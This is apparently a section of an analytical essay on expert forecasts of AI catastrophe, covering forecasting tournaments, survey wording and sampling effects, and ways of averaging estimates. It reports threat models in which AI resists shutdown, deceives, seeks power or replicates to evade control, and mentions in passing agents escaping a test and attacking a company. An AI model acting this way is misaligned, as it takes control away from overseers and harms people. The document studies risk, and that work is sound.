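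The formula also combines median forecasts, which may not give the median of the forecasters' combined estimates. For example, if three forecasters give rapid progress 20%, 50% and 80%, and put the danger in that case at 1%, 10% and 2% respectively, the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 0.2%, 5% and 1.6%, with a median of 1.6%. The formula also leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress, where many people would put most of their probability. A third scenario could be added, but it would require a third conditional forecast. Finally, the fivefold ratio does not measure what slowing AI down would achieve, since worlds with rapid progress may differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways.

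The pace of AI progress matters more for some dangers than for others. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the same wave, the median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and about 50% more, $70 billion, with rapid progress. The forecast risk of the catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

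In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen as AI advanced, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Four steps from capability to catastrophe

People who expect AI to transform society disagree on at least four questions about whether a capable system would lead to catastrophe: whether it will pursue aims of its own, whether people will notice and fix its faults in time, how fast it will spread through the economy, and how well institutions will respond. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts such disagreements by whether the disputed premise is about definitions, facts, causes or morals. These four questions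 are mainly about causes, so two people could agree on what AGI means and what today's systems can do and still disagree on all four.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares are the best-known pessimists about what an advanced AI system would aim for. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system's aims are. The system ends up with whatever drives happened to produce good performance in training, and in new circumstances those drives can produce behavior its makers never intended. The book compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced a species that invents calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence with almost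 any aim could kill everyone, without hating anyone, by using the resources people need to live.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, also expects machines to surpass human intelligence, but he rejects this picture. He thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, cannot reach that level. He expects their successors to plan their actions to satisfy objectives that engineers build in, including guardrails the systems cannot override. In his view, humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and a machine can be highly intelligent without that desire.

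The main reply to LeCun is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will adopt similar intermediate ones, because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with nearly any goal. A system whose only goal was to add money to a bank account would have a reason to resist being switched off, even without an instinct for dominance. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues added that even limited goals can create this incentive and that it is hard to write constraints that remove it.

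Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thinks the danger comes from combining intelligence with agency, the capacity to pursue goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training methods can lead to deception and self-preservation. It proposes instead building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Bengio argues that even a small chance of losing everything justifies a change of course, and that nobody can currently rule out such a catastrophe.

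Sceptics reply that this shows catastrophe is possible but gives little indication of how probable it is. Several sceptics in the 2023 study accepted that a system could acquire dangerous aims but saw no compelling reason to think these more likely than harmless ones. They also argued that deception and violence use up resources and are risky for whoever tries them. These arguments count against a claim that catastrophe is probable, but not against Bengio's moral premise about how much risk is acceptable, which some of the sceptics shared. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

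LeCun also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the second step, whether people will catch faults in time. He compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such refinement works only if engineers survive their failures. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would not let anyone try again, so methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system that could defeat humanity.

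The argument behind warnings about unchecked AI depends on a fairly sudden jump in ability. If AI improves smoothly, the first badly flawed system powerful enough to be a threat will have many near-equals. A concerned participant in the 2023 study called this one of the best sceptical points. Even a superintelligent system might fail to hack military computers if many systems almost as able had an interest in stopping it. Those systems might also prefer to uphold the existing social and economic order, though it is unclear whether they would side with humans.

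Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concentrate on the last two steps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with very large effects. Electricity is Level 8 on the Technological Richter Scale, the level most LEAP experts now consider most likely for AI by 2040. (Narayanan is also a co-author of the report by Murphy and colleagues that introduced LEAP.) He and Kapoor expect AI to have an effect of this size over decades, because its use spreads only as fast as people, companies and laws can change, even if methods improve quickly in the laboratory. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and this gives people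 time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control systems more capable than themselves by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the most detailed argument for expecting AI to have a large effect but pose only a modest danger. The argument is weakest when applied to AI research. A company that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or factories to adopt anything, so the adoption delays that the paper relies on may not apply where critics most expect an acceleration.

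Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that help society withstand failures, and they warn that confining AI to a few developers would create single points of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt because they expect the decisive failure to leave no society that could recover. Sceptics in the 2023 study trusted people to react as dangers grew. Concerned participants expected the commercial and strategic rewards for moving first to make companies and governments careless.

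### Eight weeks of structured argument

The XPT ended without agreement, and some readers suspected that its participants had never properly engaged with each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would bring them closer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

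Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven, who were concerned about AI, were safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Some of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks both groups wrote forecasts, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

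Their central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included human extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

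After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but the sceptics had little influence on this. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming explains almost none of this gap. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. If we assume that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it reaches this level, we can divide each group's risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI. The risk if powerful AI arrives is then about 0.13%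 for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they show that nearly all of the gap comes from disagreement about how likely powerful AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that the two sides had misunderstood each other. At the end of the study, they asked all participants for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants' summaries of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own, and vice versa. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence against misunderstanding. I would not conclude much more from it, since a person can summarise an argument accurately without considering it with an open mind.

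The other explanations were different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the more distant future, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Questions that would narrow or widen the gap

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their views closer together. To test this, participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast of existential risk. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how high they would put the existential risk if it did.

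A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If an event would terrify everyone but almost certainly won't happen, people can expect to learn little by waiting to see whether it does. The study therefore weighted the disagreement that would remain after each answer by how likely that answer was. It did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and used the median pair's result for each question.

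| Question, resolving by 2030 unless stated | Sceptics' median probability | Concerned group's median probability | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | Closes 5.4% |
| A robotic AI system assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | Closes 2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | Closes 2.1% |
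| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Closes 2.0% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 2% | 10% | Closes 1.6% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% | Closes 1.4% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 2% | 43% | Widens 5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | Widens 10.3% |

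METR, called ARC Evals at the time, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question about its findings was the best crux for narrowing the gap, but it would close only about 5% of it. A ten-minute version of the same question scored slightly higher, at 5.7%. The order of the weaker cruxes is unreliable because there were so few participants.

In the median pair on the METR question, the sceptic starts at 0.20% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds these abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned participant's estimate rises to 30.5% and the sceptic's to only 0.22%, which widens the gap. If it doesn't, the concerned participant's estimate falls to 19.4% and the sceptic's barely changes. Both consider the second result likelier, so the expected gap shrinks by about one point. This narrowing would come mainly from the concerned participant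 becoming less worried after several years without such a finding.

Other sceptics would react more strongly to a positive finding, with the group's median forecast rising from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, and a person's current forecast limits how much they can expect to change it. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later being at 1% or above, because a greater chance would put their current forecast above 0.1%. The expected changes are therefore small partly because the sceptics started so low.

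The question about economic growth bears most directly on whether transformation implies danger. World output has never grown by close to 15% in a year, so growth that fast would be clear evidence that AI was having an enormous effect. Yet ten participants said it would raise their estimate of existential risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, six would worry less and five would worry more. Some reasoned that an economy can grow this fast only if people have learned to control powerful AI. Others took such growth as a sign that AI had become capable enough to be dangerous. Both inferences are reasonable, and rapid growth alone wouldn't show which is right.

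For the years to 2030, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. If alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median sceptic would not adjust theirs. If experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's estimate would still not change.

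These answers call for some caution because people may not react to events as they predict. For a scenario with two increasingly deadly AI incidents, the concerned group's median estimate was 37% when participants had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had about an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but three of them had already lowered theirs during the project because of political attention.

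### Forecasts over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer to agreeing on a broader question about a longer period. The institute asked about extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

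| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

(The medians for the separate periods don't add up exactly to those for the whole.)

The table only partly supports the view that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about its date, because both the event and the period in the question changed. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the broader set of harms by the same date it was less than five times as high. Most of the narrowing in relative terms therefore came from counting lesser harms rather than from extending the period.

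When estimating outcomes by 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But for a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median was 4% and the concerned group's was 2%.

Timing still explains much of the disagreement between the two groups. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, even though both expected powerful AI this century. The sceptics attributed the delay to slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that would still need humans. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the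 concerned group.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about which claims count as extraordinary, not about AI itself. Everyone accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a century. The concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are, when so many large animals had died out after humans arrived.

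The two sides also break the problem down differently. Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list what must go right for it to survive. Suppose extinction requires four steps, each with a 30% chance given the ones before. The chance of extinction is then 0.8%. Now suppose survival requires four steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of survival is then 41%, which puts extinction at 59%. Every step in either list can look reasonable, so the choice of list may affect the answer as much as any fact about AI.

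Karger gives a similar account in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. He says sceptics expect gradual change and see the world as more resilient, and that the groups disagree about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI. Neither outlook is obviously unreasonable, since bold predictions about technology have often failed but major changes have sometimes come quickly.

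### What follows automated AI research

People who build and study AI agree and disagree in a similar way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before a year of rapid progress.

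Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path to automated AI research, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then takes over parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One company researcher expected that a model that is very good at coding would already be almost good enough for machine-learning research.

The forecasts diverged beyond that point. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that gets faster with each round and eventually needs no human help. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but technical reasons to doubt explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between running experiments and having good research ideas, and many of them expected having good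 ideas to be harder to automate.

Despite doubts about an explosion, 20 of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen expected automated research to amplify other AI risks, and 17 feared that people and institutions would fall behind, both of which can happen at a pace much slower than an explosion.

The interviews also bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption gives society time. Of the 20 researchers who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, six gave mixed answers, and four expected public release. Those who expected internal use reasoned that a company gains more by speeding up its own research than by renting the model to competitors. Those who expected public release said that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. If companies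 do keep these models internal, the most consequential use of AI will depend very little on how fast the rest of the economy adopts it.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said their field rewards criticism and they remember decades of broken promises. Sceptics noted that companies have financial reasons to exaggerate. Selection may also contribute to the difference, since several participants said firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

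Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their 25 participants through referrals and contacts from an AI safety training programme, so the count of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to all AI researchers. The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals, and they show how far people can agree about the technology and still disagree about what to do. Some wanted red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crossed them. One company researcher argued against setting one now, because AI might reach it and turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

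## How question wording, sampling and averaging change the number

A count such as 20 out of 25 depends heavily on who agreed to an interview. Surveys with thousands of respondents have a milder version of this problem. In these surveys, small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot, and someone has to decide how to combine the answers into one figure. ESPAI is a good survey for studying these effects because Katja Grace and her colleagues deliberately ask about the same thing in several ways.

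### How ESPAI asks about extinction

For the 2024 round, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the survey probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues the organisers take names from. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many of Hubinger's colleagues agree with him.

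The method was nearly the same in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that a $50 reward raised the response rate in a small pilot group, and the organisers then offered it to everyone. They got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions, and the survey software randomly assigns the versions. If two random groups answer differently, the wording is the likely reason. In 2023, about half of the respondents got a general question about extinction, and the rest got one of two variants. Nearly everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad.

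| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
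| Share of the 100% for "extremely bad" effects such as extinction, supposing that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism seems to have made extinction easier to imagine, and people tend to rate what they can imagine as more probable.

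The 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either respondents expect nearly all of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline. In both cases, the lack of a deadline in ESPAI's general question explains little of why its results differ from those of surveys that ask about 2100.

The question about five possible effects produced a much lower mean than the direct questions, 9.0% against 16.2% for the general version, although the respondents came from the same pool. It asked them to suppose that HLMI exists, which should, if anything, have raised their answers. A likely reason for the lower mean is that people dividing 100% among several outcomes must leave room for the good ones, whereas people estimating the chance of a single disaster can forget about them. The median was 5% in both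 formats, so the difference appears only in the means.

The 2024 median of 10% looks sensitive to small changes in the answers. The organisers also pooled the answers to all three extinction questions, which came from 1,489 people. Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10% for this pool too. But only 51% of these people gave 10% or more, so if two dozen of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%.

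Open questions also give a different impression. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, respondents named their main worry in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. In ESPAI 2024, where respondents rated a list of scenarios, 46% said powerful AI with badly set goals warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 83% said the same of false information such as deepfakes. A researcher could consistently give both kinds of answer, because a danger can be serious without being the first to come to mind.

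### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

One strange result in ESPAI is the 69-year gap between two forecasts from 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, but gave "full automation of labour" the same chance only by 2116.

The definitions are nearly the same. Full automation is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and HLMI when they could do every task better and more cheaply. For both, respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they were 69 years apart, and in 2024 they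 were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098.

Grace and her colleagues don't know why, but the questions differ in ways that could matter. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or counted the time employers take to adopt machines, although the question told them not to.

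Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Half of them named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. The organisers have seen this pattern in every round and can't tell which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds a third method. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they entered it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years.

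Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than any single date, because the wording stays the same. The 50% year for full automation moved earlier, as did the one for HLMI, going from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 and then 2098. But the direction of change can depend on which probability is used. The year in which HLMI reaches a 10% chance was 2025 in the 2016 round and 2027 in the 2023 round, so by that measure researchers had come to expect HLMI slightly later.

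### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A far larger wording effect appeared in an experiment with members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute published it in its 2023 report on the XPT, by Ezra Karger and colleagues. When college graduates gave the risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. (The ESPAI preprint describes the question as one about AI, while other accounts describe it as one about extinction from any cause.)

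The experiment changed the answer format and supplied examples at the same time, so it can't show which change affected the answers. Either could plausibly matter. People tend to answer in whole numbers on a percentage scale, and the smallest whole number above zero is already 1 in 100. The lightning example gives them a reference point for a small risk. People who answered 1 in 15 million were rating the end of humanity as 50 times less likely than the lightning strike they had just read about. Neither median probably measures an opinion these people held before they were asked.

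Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the same problem probably doesn't affect the AI researchers' 5% much. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of those stood for tiny chances. She adds that researchers have, as far as she knows, observed the effect only once, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher answers than people who hadn't.

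Her argument about whole numbers is persuasive for people who hold a definite belief, but many respondents may have none and settle on 5% because it feels small yet respectable. The observation about people who had thought more is weaker evidence, since those who already worry about AI are likely to think about it more. A simple test would be to randomly assign half the respondents in the next ESPAI to each of the two formats that Karger and colleagues used. Four groups would be better, because they would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples.

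Other people's forecasts can also influence respondents. One reader of the XPT's results noticed that its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The experts' final median was close, at 3%. The similarity may be a coincidence or a sensible use of earlier work, but the XPT is less independent of earlier surveys than a table of results suggests.

### Who answers and who stays away

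Many critics worry about ESPAI's response rate. About 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not take part in 2023. If researchers who find talk of extinction silly were more likely to ignore the invitation, the published median is too high. The responses alone can't rule this out, because if every missing researcher had answered 0%, the median for the whole group would also be 0%. Determining whether the nonrespondents think differently requires evidence about them.

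Grace first replies in the FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have declined because of the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Respondents skipped few of the questions they saw.

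Her best evidence comes from the respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They gave extinction a median probability of 5%, the same as everyone else. Someone who has hardly considered a danger is unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire in order to warn people about it.

Some researchers decline to take part because they object to the survey itself. In 2024 the organisers sent a link where people could explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and two of them gave reasons of this kind, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from present ones. Grace thinks such people could make up around 10% of non-respondents, but doubts there are that many.

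Suppose the missing researchers include such objectors, that all the objectors would have answered 0%, and that the other missing researchers resemble the respondents. In 2023 the objectors would have been 8.5% of the people contacted, and the true median would be at the respondents' 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5% by Grace's figures. The same assumptions also lead to about the 45th percentile for 2024, but 49% of respondents that year gave less than 10%, so the median would drop below 10%. The finding that a typical published researcher gives at least 5% can therefore withstand a fair amount of this bias, but the rise to 10% can't.

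Other biases run in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond in 2023, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. If they had responded at the average rate, the overall figures would have been slightly higher.

Most other samples in the news lack comparable checks. At the 2026 Harvard event, the audience's median answer before anyone spoke was in the 40% to 60% band, several times the figure for published researchers. The audience chose to attend, so their answers can't show what students, academics or the public think. They are useful for studying how an event changes attendees' minds, which was the survey's purpose.

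The Cybernews survey of October 2026 had only 103 respondents, all of whom had worked on AI papers. Of these, 30.4% found a major risk from self-improving AI very plausible. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, that figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which doesn't cover the larger uncertainty about who chose to reply.

A new survey can also appear to show that researchers have shifted towards favouring a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In ESPAI 2024, only 34% preferred slower progress, while 34% preferred faster progress and 29% chose the current speed. But ESPAI asked which global pace over the next five years would make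 respondents most optimistic for humanity, which is not quite the same as asking whether they support a policy. The results are also nearly two years apart, and in that time OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't establish that.

Interviews with insiders are even more selective. Smartmania describes a series for which the non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade had released 12 of the interviews at the time. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% comes from this series, as does one of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the figure absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that mostly those with something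 to say agreed to take part, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

Close agreement within a large group may provide little information if its members rely on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to ESPAI's general question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. These answers amount to fewer than 241 independent opinions, because developers train their models on overlapping text, which very likely includes reports on ESPAI and commentary on it. Human forecasters who read the same essays and talk to the same friends have a weaker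 form of this problem, so treating their forecasts as independent also overstates the evidence.

### Three averages of the same five forecasts

Suppose five people put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean of their estimates is 15.2% and the median is 5%. Another common summary, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 50% becomes 1. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is about 0.042, which converts back to a probability of 0.042/1.042, or 4.0%.

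Changing one forecast at a time shows what each summary responds to.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Highest forecast rises to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest forecast falls to 0.0001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Middle forecast rises to 10% | 16.2% | 10% | 4.7% |

The mean mostly reflects the highest forecasts. In the original example, the person at 50% contributes 10 of the 15.2 points, and it makes almost no difference whether the most sceptical person says one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to that difference, perhaps too sensitive. A single forecast of exactly 0%, such as Huang's, would make it zero whatever the other four people believed. The extremes don't affect the median, but it can double when one person in the middle changes their mind, and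 ESPAI's median moved in much this way in 2024.

The best summary depends on what the forecasts represent. If one of the five people is right about AI and nobody can tell which, each forecast should get a weight of one fifth, and the risk is the mean, 15.2%. If all five are making rough estimates of the same quantity, and each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. The median is safer when some answers may be jokes or typing errors. All three summaries hide how much the forecasters disagree. For example, five people who all answered 5% would have the same median as these five. Reporting the quartiles as well would show most of the disagreement.

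ESPAI's dates come from another kind of average. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, showing how the probability of HLMI grows over time. They then average these probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Because this date comes from a mean of probabilities, it may differ from the date the median researcher would name. People who wrote "never" are included, with their answer entered as 100 million years, which lowers the average for every year of practical interest. The 2047 date therefore reflects the answers of both researchers who believe HLMI is close and researchers who believe it is impossible, although neither group would give that date.

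### When a vote share became a probability

The result of a careful survey can still be misstated. In its first wave, in 2025, the LEAP panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. No instrument measures which of these has happened, so the Forecasting Research Institute used intersubjective resolution, in which respondents predict what a group of people will later say. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general state of AI. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

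The panelists had predicted a share of votes, but the institute then reported their answer as a probability, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, since a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

Three hypothetical panelists forecast the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" in 2030. Anna is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that the share will be 23%. Ben sees a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that everybody chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. He reports the average share he expects, which is also 23%. Clara agrees with Ben but reports the single most likely share, so she answers 0%. Because Anna and Ben give the same answer despite expecting different futures, and Clara's answer differs from Ben's only in how she summarizes the same forecast,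 readers can't recover the panelists' probabilities from their answers alone.

A forum user raised the problem in November 2025, and the blogger titotal took it up. By 2 December the institute had changed the report. In the revised sentence, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its public announcement, and titotal published a full account of the error a few days later. The correction changed the meaning of the number but not its value. This matters for combining forecasts of pace and danger, because a reader would naturally use a figure like 23% as P(rapid) in the formula for the total risk of catastrophe.

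The same forum user also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and the panelists had no option below it. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose "slow", the same answer as someone who expected a great deal of progress. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" includes anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. He defended the panel vote as a way to reward good predictions about a question that no statistic will settle, but agreed that the published summary should have included the words "best match".

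Intersubjective resolution can yield a real probability if the question has a yes-or-no answer. For example, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That forecast can turn out right or wrong, so it can be given a Brier score. It is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, and the panel could agree that AGI exists before it does or only well afterward.

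## Why a small probability of catastrophe is hard to test

Forecasts of extinction are hard to test even when careful wording makes clear what the forecaster is predicting. The probabilities are so small that survival, the most likely outcome, is consistent with nearly all of them. In the XPT, for example, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

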